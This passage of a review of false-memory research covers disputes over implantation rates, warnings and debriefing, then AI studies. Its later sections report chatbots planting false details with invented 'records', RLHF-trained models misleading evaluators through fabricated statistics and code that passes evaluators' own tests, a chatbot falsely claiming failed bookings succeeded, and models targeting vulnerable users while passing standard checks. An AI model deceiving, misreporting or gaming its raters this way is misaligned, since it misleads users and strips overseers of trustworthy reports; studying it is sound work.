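*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), a review of published results that appeared before the mega-analysis, reached a lower figure. It distinguished between believing that an event occurred, having some experience of recollecting it, and being confident in that recollection, which researchers often combine. On average, 47% of participants in implantation studies had some experience of recollecting the false event, but only 15% had one that judges would probably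 rate as a full memory.

They also reviewed two milder methods. In the first, people rate how likely it is that a childhood event happened, imagine the event, and then rate it again. In the second, researchers give people false feedback, such as the invented profile about hard-boiled eggs. Both methods raised belief slightly on average, but people still thought the events unlikely. A small average change can include a minority who changed their minds completely, as the belief ratings in the mega-analysis suggest.

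At least seven commentaries followed. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, argued that 15% would be a serious problem even if it were correct, and that the true figure was higher. They objected most strongly to treating any figure as an upper bound on susceptibility, because false memories become more common and more detailed with each interview. Rates rose across interviews in some studies. In an experiment by Hyman, Husband and Billings (1995), nobody recalled the false event in the first interview, 18% did in the second, and 25% did in the third. In Loftus and Pickrell's study, however, no additional participants formed the false memory during the interviews.

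In a related criticism, Scoboria and colleagues said that Brewin and Andrews had averaged across studies with different methods and definitions, and had mentioned but then ignored the factors that raise or lower the rate. This is a good objection to using 15% as a general limit, because an average over weak and strong procedures does not show how often the strongest ones produce false memories. The mega-analysis found a rate of 46% when several of the factors that raise it were combined.

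This objection is weaker if the 15% is read as a count of full memories, which is what Brewin and Andrews were estimating. Scoboria and colleagues' own rate for full and robust memories was 22%, seven percentage points higher. Much of the remaining argument was about whether partial memories count.

In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews said that only one commentary had made a substantial criticism of their methods, which was that they had left out relevant research. They replied that the omitted studies did not concern childhood events, and that their critics were stretching the term "false memory" to suit the argument. Their complaint is reasonable, since misreporting a traffic sign is a much smaller error than remembering an invented childhood accident. But redefining the term can also lower the estimates, as Andrews and Brewin's next paper showed.

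### Counting core details in the Irish transcripts

Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts alongside their results, so other researchers could check the coding. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), re-read the accounts of the 43 people whom the Irish judges had classified as having a false memory. They looked for six core details of the story each person had received:

- The child was about five.
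- The child was lost for a long time.
- The child cried.
- It happened in the shopping centre named in the story.
- An elderly woman found the child and helped.
- The child was reunited with the family.

For each detail, they recorded whether the person explicitly recalled it, recalled something different, was unsure, said they did not remember it, or did not mention it. On average, people recalled about one and a half of the six details. Those with full memories averaged 2.70 and those with partial memories 1.09, and nobody recalled more than four. Two of the ten people with full memories, and 58% of the 33 with partial memories, did not recall being lost.

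The last result weakens the 35% rate the most. Someone who remembers a kind old woman in a shop, but not getting lost, remembers at most a fragment of the event the researchers invented. If a false memory of the event has to include being lost, about 22 of the 123 participants (18%) had one.

Andrews and Brewin then looked for signs that people were describing real events. In the whole sample, 31% mentioned a similar experience that differed from the story, such as getting lost somewhere else or being left behind rather than lost. Of the 43 people with coded false memories, 22 (51%) did so, compared with about 16 of the other 80 (20%).

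Finally, they proposed that researchers counting false memories should exclude people who may have had a similar real experience, require a minimum of core details, and consider whether participants themselves say they remember. According to Szojka and colleagues, Andrews and Brewin applied these criteria to the Irish data one after another, which left 4% of participants, or about five people, counted as having a false memory.

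The claims became stronger outside the journal. In Scientific American, Andrews and Brewin emphasized that no participant had remembered all six elements. According to Royal Holloway's January 2025 press statement, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, half of those with coded false memories "had actually been lost before". The transcripts show only that they described having been lost, and some of those memories may themselves be mistaken.

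### The replies to the 4% estimate

Wade, Loftus and three co-authors replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that fragments of real experience do not make a memory true. Under the theory that people rebuild the past from many sources, a false memory should contain general knowledge, guesses and remnants of accurate memories.

For example, suppose a woman got lost in a supermarket when she was eight. After reading the false story, she remembers crying in a shopping centre at five while an old woman held her hand. She says the shelves looked like those in the supermarket near her aunt's house. Andrews and Brewin's exclusions could remove her because she may be describing a real event. According to their critics, she is a typical case of a false memory, built from a true one.

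The gap between 51% and 20% could mean that people with a real experience simply reported it, or that the experience gave them material for building a false memory. People who remembered more may also have said more, and so had more chances to mention something similar. No record exists of what happened to these people at age five, so the transcripts cannot show which explanation is right.

Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, defended the Irish coding. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary, Murphy and Greene called the choice of six details arbitrary and pointed out that the count gives each detail the same weight, so naming the shopping centre counts for as much as having been lost. The count also ignores how rich the account is and how clear the memory seemed to the person. None of the people with full memories mentioned being five, but few people state their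 age when describing a childhood memory. This weakens the point that nobody recalled all six details.

Shaw and Porter's ten-detail rule contributed to their disputed 70% rate, but a fixed list of details can err in the opposite direction by missing people who remember something and leave out the listed details. Applying a similar test to true events could show whether the six-detail test is too strict. If people recalled only two of six core details from real events that their relatives had described, a score of 1.47 would look less like a failure to remember. However, Andrews and Brewin counted core details only in the 43 accounts of the false event.

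Szojka and colleagues agreed with Andrews and Brewin that the usual rates are too high, but they criticized both teams' coding. The lowest agreement between the Irish judges was 0.60, and between Andrews and Brewin's it was 0.49, with substantial disagreement about two of the six details. They doubt that another team could reproduce either result even with the same instructions. They also ask whether researchers should say that a person has a false memory if she does not think she remembers the event. The question favours the self-reported rate of 14%. (They describe the 14% as a share of the people with coded false memories, but it is a share of all 123 participants.)

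The argument has lasted partly because lawyers use these figures. Loftus estimates that she has consulted or testified in about 300 cases involving memory, according to Drouin and colleagues. Wade and her co-authors think laboratory rates may understate what happens in real cases, where the pressure to remember can be stronger and last longer. Szojka and colleagues think the rates may overstate what happens with allegations of child sexual abuse, because the suggestion would be less plausible, children are reluctant to report abuse, and professionals question the account several times before any trial. Neither side has a rate from real cases, so whether the laboratory rates are too high or too low remains a matter of judgement. The answer probably varies with the setting, since a long investigation by people who expect a confession is very different from a careful interview by someone trained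 to avoid leading questions.

In October 2025, Drouin and colleagues reviewed the whole exchange for expert witnesses. They conclude that the re-analysis does not seriously challenge the finding that researchers can implant false memories, whatever the rate. They ask researchers to agree on what "full" and "partial" mean, and to state which one each result refers to. Lindsay and colleagues made the same request in 2004, when they warned against adding the categories together.

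### Several rates from the same 123 people

Each row of this table describes the Irish participants after the same booklet and the same two interviews.

| What counts | Who decides | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false memory that survives Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | Andrews and Brewin | about 5 | 4% |
| A full false memory | Irish judges | 10 | 8% |
| Saying "I remember it" | The participant | 17 | 14% |
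| A full or partial memory that includes being lost | Irish judges, then Andrews and Brewin | about 22 | 18% |
| A full or partial false memory | Irish judges | 43 | 35% |
| Remembering the event or believing that it happened | The participant | about 81 | 66% |

The 35% rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Changing the definition of a false memory moves the rate by more than 60 points, so a larger sample would do little to end the disagreement.

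The 4% is a reasonable estimate of how many people remembered the invented episode, roughly as suggested, with no sign that they were drawing on something similar. It is a poor estimate of how many people the procedure misled, because it leaves out anyone who mixed the story with their own past. The 35% includes too many people, since about half of them did not recall the central fact of the story. The 14% is easiest to interpret because it is based on what people said when asked directly, although a yes or no answer doesn't show any doubt they had.

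The 66% may matter most to someone deciding whether to sign a statement or approve a piece of work, though the study has no baseline for it.

A control group would provide that baseline and also reduce the uncertainty in the 35%. Researchers could screen and interview people in the same way, but without the false story, and ask whether they had ever got lost in a shopping centre at about age five. Their answers would show how many people already remembered or believed in such an event, which Andrews and Brewin had to infer from stray remarks in the transcripts.

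## Experiments on warning people and undoing the suggestion

Most of the rates so far come from people who had no reason to suspect they were being misled. But an employer can warn evaluators of AI in advance that some of what they read may be false. Researchers have tested warnings before and after the misleading information, lessons in how false memories form, and full explanations at the end of a study. Most of these lower the rates, though by very different amounts.

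### Noticing the error while reading it

Discrepancy detection, noticing that a suggestion conflicts with what one remembers, can fail at several points. Suppose a woman saw a Datsun stopped at a yield sign and now reads a question about whether another car passed while the Datsun was stopped at the stop sign. To catch the error, she must have noticed the yield sign, think of it while reading, and realise that the two signs conflict. Because the question is about the other car, she has little reason to think about the sign and may miss the error, even if she could have named the right sign a minute earlier.

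Higham et al. (2017) think warnings given beforehand probably work because people can look for the misinformation and identify it when it first appears. In a 1982 experiment, Greene, Flynn and Loftus told some people that the police cadet who wrote a report on the event was inexperienced. According to Blank and Launay's *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (2014), this warning reduced the misinformation effect but did not remove it when people heard it before the report, and did not reduce the effect when they heard it afterwards. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) describes a newer study, led by Jessica Karanian, in which advance warnings also reduced errors when people had to recall an event repeatedly.

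A warning cannot help people remember a detail they never noticed. Many viewers of the Datsun slides may have missed the sign altogether, so even if they had distrusted the misleading question, they would have had to guess.

### Warnings that come afterwards

People often learn that a source was unreliable only after reading it, so Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which the warning came after the misleading information, immediately before the memory test. Because people had already read the information, the warning could affect only how they searched their memories and what they chose to report.

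Eight of the papers allowed a full comparison of people's accuracy with and without a warning:

| | No warning | Warning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading information | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct without misleading information | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Misinformation effect | 23.2 points | 8.1 points |

About a third of the effect remained with the warning. The result was similar for how often people accepted the suggested detail. Misleading information raised acceptance by 24.6 points without a warning and by 9.1 points with one.

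Blank and Launay also give a higher figure, 43%, for how much of the effect remains after a warning. It comes from odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer without misleading information by the odds with it. The average odds ratio was 3.40 without a warning and 1.47 with one, and 1.47 is 43% of 3.40. But an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so even a warning that worked perfectly would have left 29% by this measure. The accuracy figures give a better estimate.

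Warned people were also slightly less accurate, by three points, on details nobody had misled them about. That drop could be due to chance, but other researchers have found a similar one, which they call the tainted truth effect. People who hear that a text contains errors may start to doubt the true parts as well. A reviewer who has heard many warnings about false claims might likewise reject sound work.

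The results varied widely, with some warnings removing the effect and others doing nothing. The warnings themselves differed in how much they told people:

- Some mentioned only that the text might contain mistakes.
- Others stated that it did contain mistakes.
- A stricter kind told people that the text did not contain the right answer to any question on the test.
- The most specific named the false detail.

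More specific warnings did not reliably work better, and neither did warnings that attacked the source's competence or neutrality. This is encouraging for anyone who must warn people without knowing which statements are false. However, the analysis included few studies of some types of warning, so it could have missed real differences.

Explaining the deception seemed to work best. In three studies, the researchers told participants before the test why they had planted false details and how the experiment worked, and no reliable misinformation effect remained. But there were only three studies, Blank co-wrote two of them, and in a more cautious analysis the advantage over other warnings could be due to chance. Researchers can also give this explanation only because they wrote the false text and know it is false. Blank and Launay regard this as a weakness of much of the research, since the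 police seldom know whether a witness has heard misinformation, or what it was.

### Teaching people how false memories form

An interviewer who does not know the truth can still teach people how memory goes wrong. Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, using false childhood memories they had implanted. Students' parents supplied two true events and approved two plausible false ones, such as getting lost or running away. Over three interviews, one group received little suggestion beyond being told that their parents had described the events. The interviewers urged the other group to try harder to remember, praised the details they produced and led them through imagining the scenes.

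In a fourth session, the researchers reminded the students that what seems like a memory can come from a photograph or a family story. In a fifth, a new interviewer explained that repeated interviews can create false memories by accident. Neither technique involved telling the students which events were false.

| Students coded as having a false memory | Little suggestion | Heavy suggestion |
|---|---|---|
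| First interview | about 15% | about 25% |
| Third interview | 27% | 56% |
| After both techniques | 15% | 23% |

The techniques reversed roughly the increase from the repeated interviews, but did not bring the rates below those of the first interview. Memories of the true events changed less, which suggests that the students had not simply become doubtful about everything.

False beliefs were harder to undo. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that after both techniques, about 60% of the students in the heavy-suggestion group still believed the false event had happened. A year later the rate of false memories was down to 5%, but about a quarter of participants still believed in or remembered the event. The researchers had told everyone the truth by then, so the low rate at one year does not show how long the techniques alone would have worked.

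*Can Rich False Memories of Autobiographical Events Be Reversed Again* (Wachendörfer, Heinz and Oeberst, 2025) retested the two techniques of Oeberst and colleagues. Both worked again, reducing false memories without affecting the quality of true ones. Two of the paper's three authors had worked on the original study.

Similar lessons have had small effects on memory for details of a witnessed event. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, Spearing, Mah and colleagues misled people about a mock crime, then showed half of them a video about the sources of memories and how false ones arise, and the other half a video about musical instruments. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first group was right about 64% of the details they had been misled about, compared with 59% for the second group. In a second experiment,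 the figures were about 62% and 56%.

Bücken and colleagues then tested a more active version on students in Belgium, without involving parents. The students first marked which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, the researchers listed five events that each student had supposedly confirmed. The student had actually denied one of them, either breaking something valuable in a shop or losing their swimming trunks in a pool. After imagining the denied event, 18.4% of 294 students reported a false belief or memory, mostly a belief.

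The next day, about half of the students watched a video about memory, did three exercises in telling apart what they had seen, heard and imagined, and got feedback on their mistakes. The others learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. Afterwards, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the untrained group reported a false belief or memory. Bücken and colleagues had hoped that training would halve the rate of false reports that included extra details, but the rate was 13.1% with training and 11.5% without, which makes an effect of that size unlikely.

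The source of the suggestion may explain the difference from Oeberst's results. Oeberst's students could ask themselves whether an image came from a parent's story. The Belgian students believed they were reading their own earlier answers, and few people expect their own records to be wrong. Training that encourages people to distrust other sources may therefore have little effect. A reviewer who reads "as you noted earlier" in an AI system's summary faces a similar suggestion. But the studies also differed in other ways. The Belgian study ran entirely online, and only ten students had reported a false memory before the training, so there were few false memories to undo.

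### Telling people the truth

After the mall replication in Ireland, the interviewers gave participants a standard debriefing. They told them that the relative had not invented the story, and explained how memory can become distorted and how remembering differs from believing. Greene and colleagues asked participants about the event again right after the debriefing and, by email, three days later.

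| What participants said about getting lost | Before debriefing (123 people) | Straight after (118) | Three days later (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They remembered it | 17 (14%) | 13 (11%) | 6 (6%) |
| They believed it but did not remember it | 64 (52%) | 4 (3%) | 6 (6%) |
| Neither | 42 (34%) | 101 (86%) | 89 (88%) |

Greene and colleagues report that belief fell from 52% to 6.8% straight after debriefing and was 8% three days later. The 52% excludes everyone who remembered the event, but the two later figures include people who both remembered and believed it. Using the same definition of belief throughout, as the table does, makes the initial fall slightly larger.

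Participants' belief in the event dropped sharply within minutes, but their memories of it took days to fade. This makes sense if belief depends on who vouches for an event, because the debriefing removed the relative's testimony but not the images that participants had built up during the interviews. One participant who still believed the story attributed this to the fact that "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". Others said it was the kind of thing that would have happened, or that their relative must have been mistaken.

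In the Irish study, 13 people still remembered getting lost straight after debriefing, but nine of them said they did not believe it had happened. Three days later, only two people both remembered and believed the event, and both seem to have been thinking of a different occasion on which they got lost. The psychologist Jean Piaget described a similar memory from his own childhood, in which his nanny fought off a man who was trying to kidnap him. He learned as an adult that the nanny had invented the attack, but he could still picture it.

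Some of the fall may be due to participants admitting that they had played along. In the follow-up, 17% said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. The three-day figures are less certain than those from the interview because 22 people didn't answer the follow-up.

Corrections do not always work this well. Greene and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that arson caused a fire, then read a correction, but still blamed arson. Blank and Launay cite research suggesting that corrections work better when they explain why the original information was wrong. The Irish debriefing included such an explanation and came from the people who had invented the story.

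### Picking out the invented story

In the study by Murphy and colleagues, 85% of participants picked out the mall story as the fake, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Yet 81 of the 123 participants had said moments earlier that they remembered the event or believed it had happened, so at least 62 of those 81 must then have picked it as the fake.

So most people who accepted the story could pick it out once they knew that one of the stories was false. But the warning was unusually helpful because it told them exactly how many stories were false, which let them find the invented one by elimination. An evaluator reading a long report rarely knows how many of its claims are false, and may have no claims she is sure of for comparison.

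### A source that adapts to the warning

Researchers did not rewrite the misleading material to get past warned people in any of these experiments. The third of the effect that survived warnings in Blank and Launay's analysis is therefore what remains when the source does not adapt to the warning.

An AI system trained on human ratings could adapt to a warning given to its raters without having any information about the warning. Suppose a company tells its reviewers to distrust any summary claiming that all the tests passed, and keeps training its AI system on their ratings. Summaries that falsely make this claim will now score worse. A false claim about a part of the work that the reviewers never looked at may still score well, because they have no memory that conflicts with it. Researchers could study this without AI by showing writers of misleading accounts which details fooled warned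 readers and letting them revise the rest for the next group.

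## Experiments in which an AI system supplies the misleading text

Most of the misleading text described so far was written in advance by a researcher. A chatbot can write it during a conversation and fit it to what the person has just said. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this misleads people more often than a questionnaire does. The team, which included Loftus, used the standard misinformation design with a film of a robbery.

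### A chatbot that questions witnesses

1. Two hundred people watched a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery in a shop. It lasted two and a half minutes and they could not pause it. They then played Pac-Man for the same length of time.
2. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50. The control group answered no questions at this stage. The other three groups answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One group filled in an online form, another answered a chatbot that asked each question and moved on, and the last answered a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4, which also commented on each answer.
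3. After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the film on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of them concerned the false details, and any answer above 4 to one of these counted as a false memory. People answered the same questions again a week later.

One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. As in the stop-sign experiments, the false detail was in the background of a question about something else.

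| How people received the false details | False answers straight after | False answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The 36.4% means that people in the last group gave false answers to an average of 1.82 of the five critical questions. Even Chan and colleagues write in one place that 36.4% of users were misled. Flam reports in the newspaper column *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that about a third of the participants who got misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. An average over five questions cannot show how many people accepted any particular detail.

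The same 36% average could come from 18 people who accepted every false detail and 32 who accepted none, or from 50 people who accepted about two each. The published spread of the scores rules out the first possibility and implies that at least two-thirds of the generative chatbot group accepted one or more of the five details, compared with between 28% and 54% of the control group. The 36% average is not comparable to the 35% coded rate in the Irish mall study, which was the share of people who seemed to remember a whole invented event.

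A week later, the gap between the generative chatbot and control groups had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16. The chatbot group's rate barely changed, while the control group's nearly doubled. Chan and colleagues attribute the rise to source errors that grow as memory fades. The first test may also have contributed, because it asked the control group about the false details too, such as whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. A person could later recall the idea of a tattoo but not where it came from.

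The chatbot's advantage over the online form also shrank, from about 15 points to 8. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance could explain the remaining difference, but not the difference between the chatbot and the control group. The generative chatbot clearly misled people more than asking no questions did, and it misled them more quickly than the form did, but it is uncertain whether it misled them more in the long run.

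### What the chatbot's replies added

The scripted chatbot and the online form misled people about equally often right after the questions, so asking the questions in a chat window seems to have made little difference. The main difference came from the replies.

Chan and colleagues had told GPT-4 to assess each answer in up to 60 words and, when someone accepted a false detail, to reply that the answer matched the evidence. In one reply to the camera question, GPT-4 confirmed that there was a camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, and added that it had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces. By then the participant had encountered the false car several times, and the reply had added new details.

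The chatbot could also contradict participants who doubted a false suggestion. Another question mentioned a robber with a tattoo, though none of the robbers had one. When a participant was unsure there had been such a robber, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records, that the tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that "only a small percentage of people observed this detail". The participant later answered that one of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot had claimed to have official records, given the participant an excuse for missing the detail, and made noticing it sound like an achievement. Participants believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot, which may have made the records sound real.

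The chatbot's replies combined repetition, praise, extra detail and false evidence, each of which had misled people in earlier experiments without AI, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. No human interviewer gave the same replies for comparison, so the results also do not show that a chatbot misleads people more than a police officer would. Chan and colleagues cite one experiment that did compare a machine with a person, in which a robot that gave people wrong words before a memory test influenced them about as much as a person did.

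As in the experiment with AI-edited images, Chan and colleagues did not ask participants where they had learned each detail. They therefore count a false memory both for a participant who pictured the tattoo and for one who simply believed the police records.

They also report that the generative chatbot group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. But they calculated confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so anyone with a false memory should have scored at least 1. An average of 0.475 is possible only if it includes people with no false memories as zeros. Part of the doubling therefore comes from more people in the chatbot group having any false memories, and those who had them may have been about equally confident in both groups.

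Chan and colleagues checked 16 characteristics that might make people easier to mislead. People who had used chatbots less, knew more about AI in general, or were more interested in crime investigations gave more false answers. Age, gender and education, the three factors the team had predicted would matter, made no reliable difference. People who found the AI more trustworthy were not reliably easier to mislead either. Because the team tested 16 characteristics with only 200 people, some of these results may not hold up in another sample.

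### Discussing an article with a misleading chatbot

An evaluator is more likely to read a document than to watch a robbery, and *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, studies the reading case. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026), a news article about the experiment, describes the procedure most fully.

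Each of 180 people read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development, or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. After a short unrelated task, the researchers put them at random into five groups of 36:

- One group did nothing further.
- Two groups read a summary of the article written by GPT-4o, either accurate or with false points mixed in.
- Two groups discussed the article with GPT-4o, which either kept to the facts or slipped in false points.

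Everyone then answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about whether a particular point had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points were real and five were false. This is a better test than the one in the robbery experiment, because someone who knew that a claim came from the chatbot could correctly answer no.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot wrongly recognized the most false points and correctly recognized the fewest real ones. They were also less confident about the real points than people in the honest conditions. An evaluator in the same position might therefore credit a document with claims it never made and doubt claims it did make.

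According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih writes that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Both can be right, since an average can be higher without the difference being reliable, and a moderate effect can easily go undetected with groups of 36. The evidence is stronger that the misleading conversation misled people more than the misleading summary did.

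The size of the increase is less certain. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post, reports that the false-memory rate after the misleading conversation was 2.92 times the rate among people who only read the article. This figure is second-hand, and it is hard to interpret without the baseline rate. If the baseline was 5%, the misleading chatbot raised the rate to about 15%, and if it was 20%, to about 58%.

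In one conversation described in the same post, a reader of the shoplifting article mentioned regulation. The chatbot replied that, according to rumours, government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance, and asked for the reader's view on balancing security and privacy. The chatbot's question works like Loftus's stop-sign question, because the reader has to think about surveillance to answer it and has little reason to check whether the article mentioned it.

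A conversation can also repeat a false point or spend longer on it than a summary does. Repetition alone can strengthen a suggestion, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come from how often people saw the false points rather than from the conversation itself. Hedrih adds that participants had only one source of information, that the information had no personal importance to them, and that they were tested soon afterwards.

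### Misremembering who wrote what

People also make source errors about AI when nobody tries to mislead them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then to write one sentence explaining each idea. Participants could use a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and had to work alone on the rest.

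About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They were right about the source of 66% of the ideas and 73% of the sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how accurate people were about the source of the idea in each condition.

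| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The participant | 92% |
| The chatbot | The participant | 38% |
| The participant | The chatbot | 64% |
| The chatbot | The chatbot | 79% |

The second row is well below chance. People who had written a sentence about one of the chatbot's ideas usually took the idea for their own. Writing the sentence probably left traces of mental effort, which people took as a sign that the idea was theirs too. The task was probably easier than it is in ordinary work, because participants typed their own text but had to paste in the chatbot's and could only delete parts of it. Someone who rewrites an AI's draft has fewer cues about which parts came from the AI.

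Participants overestimated their own accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

Participants also claimed work they had never done. They said they remembered working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, and 18% of those about other problems. The researchers had put an invented name in each unfamiliar sentence about a familiar problem to keep participants from mistaking it for their own work.

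*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasive chatbots, includes another baseline of this kind. Before a conversation about public policy, the researchers showed some people a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, others a statement that it was trying to persuade them, and a third group neither. At the end, 150 of the 509 people in the third group (29.5%) reported having seen an AI label. Almost everyone in that group (98%) knew that they had talked to a chatbot, so they may have inferred that there was a label. The question itself may also have suggested it.

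That matters where a company relies on people's accounts of their own work. Suppose an AI system points out a flaw in a design and an engineer writes a paragraph explaining it. A week later, she may sincerely report that she found the flaw herself. Her manager would think a person had checked the design independently, although she had only worked on what the system showed her. This can happen even if the system's output is entirely accurate.

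### Training a model on human approval

In the robbery and article experiments, chatbots misled people because researchers had told them to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models start to mislead people without being told to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a model on human ratings.

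They compared how people judged the answers of two small language models, with about 7 billion parameters each, before and after this kind of training. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

Wen and colleagues used three training signals. For the passages, they fitted one rating model to people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and another to choices that visitors to the website Chatbot Arena had made between pairs of answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a model. They observed that people checking programs wrote two or three simple tests each, so the third signal rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59,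 close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to evaluate the answers about the passages and ten students with programming experience to evaluate the programs. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. The researchers paid more for correct judgements than for wrong ones, and did not tell the evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

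| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The first two columns of figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators caught 59% of the wrong answers before training and 35% afterwards, so they missed about four in ten of the errors they would otherwise have caught. Overall, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance.

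Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the signal, but barely changed how often the models' answers were correct. A developer who looked only at approval would have wrongly concluded that the models had improved.

Even before the AI system was trained for approval, people approved 30% to 47% of its wrong answers. The training raised that rate by 18 to 24 percentage points.

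The evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain the increase in errors. The increase also came from most evaluators rather than a few gullible ones, since between 71% and 90% made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the task and signal.

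### How the trained models misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out what training had changed. Before training, the model often contradicted itself, for instance by defending one answer at first and the other by the end. After training, it argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented or selected evidence more convincingly. In one answer about academic publishing, it presented invented statistics, and the evaluator agreed, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

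The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and less often contained the mistakes people look for first. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests.

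Training can make models misleading only if the signal rewards misleading answers. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were actually correct, accuracy rose, and wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on the imperfect signals, which could reward answers that looked right but were wrong.

An evaluator who accepted an invented statistic as part of the passage had a mistaken belief about the passage, much as the gambling students had about their own behaviour after watching doctored film. These experiments don't show that evaluators formed false memories. Evaluators had the passage in front of them while they judged an argument about it, but they usually didn't read it all, since 3,700 words take most adults about 15 minutes. Many, like the people who never noticed the stop sign, had no knowledge of their own to check the claim against.

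Unlike people in most memory experiments, these evaluators knew that an answer might be wrong. Their job was to judge whether it was, and they earned more for doing this well. The task therefore included the kind of general warning that protected some witnesses from misinformation, but the evaluators' errors still increased.

Wen and colleagues also found that a model that misleads people as a by-product of training may differ from one deliberately made deceptive. A method of reading a model's internal activity had scored 0.993 at picking out a deliberately sabotaged model's bad programs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Their version of the method did little better than guessing on the model they trained. Results from chatbots that researchers told to lie may therefore be a poor guide to models that learned to mislead from ratings.

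### Training on feedback from simulated users

Chatbot users can also rate responses by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on such feedback. Other language models simulated the users, so no real person was misled.

The model had 8 billion parameters and had already been through safety training. In each round, it held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers adjusted it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The next round started from the adjusted model. The model behaved well in almost every setting at first, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds.

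The booking example comes closest to planting a false belief. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error the user cannot see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentions the error and a thumbs-up when it tells them the flight is booked. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, which a real user would have no reason to doubt until they got to the airport.

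Williams and colleagues then tried to block the bad behaviour by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the simulated booking task, but the chatbot adapted by learning to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did not help much either, even when they made up three-quarters of it.

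In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them. Williams and colleagues reduced this group to 2% of users. The model learned to recognize these users from the character descriptions it received and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

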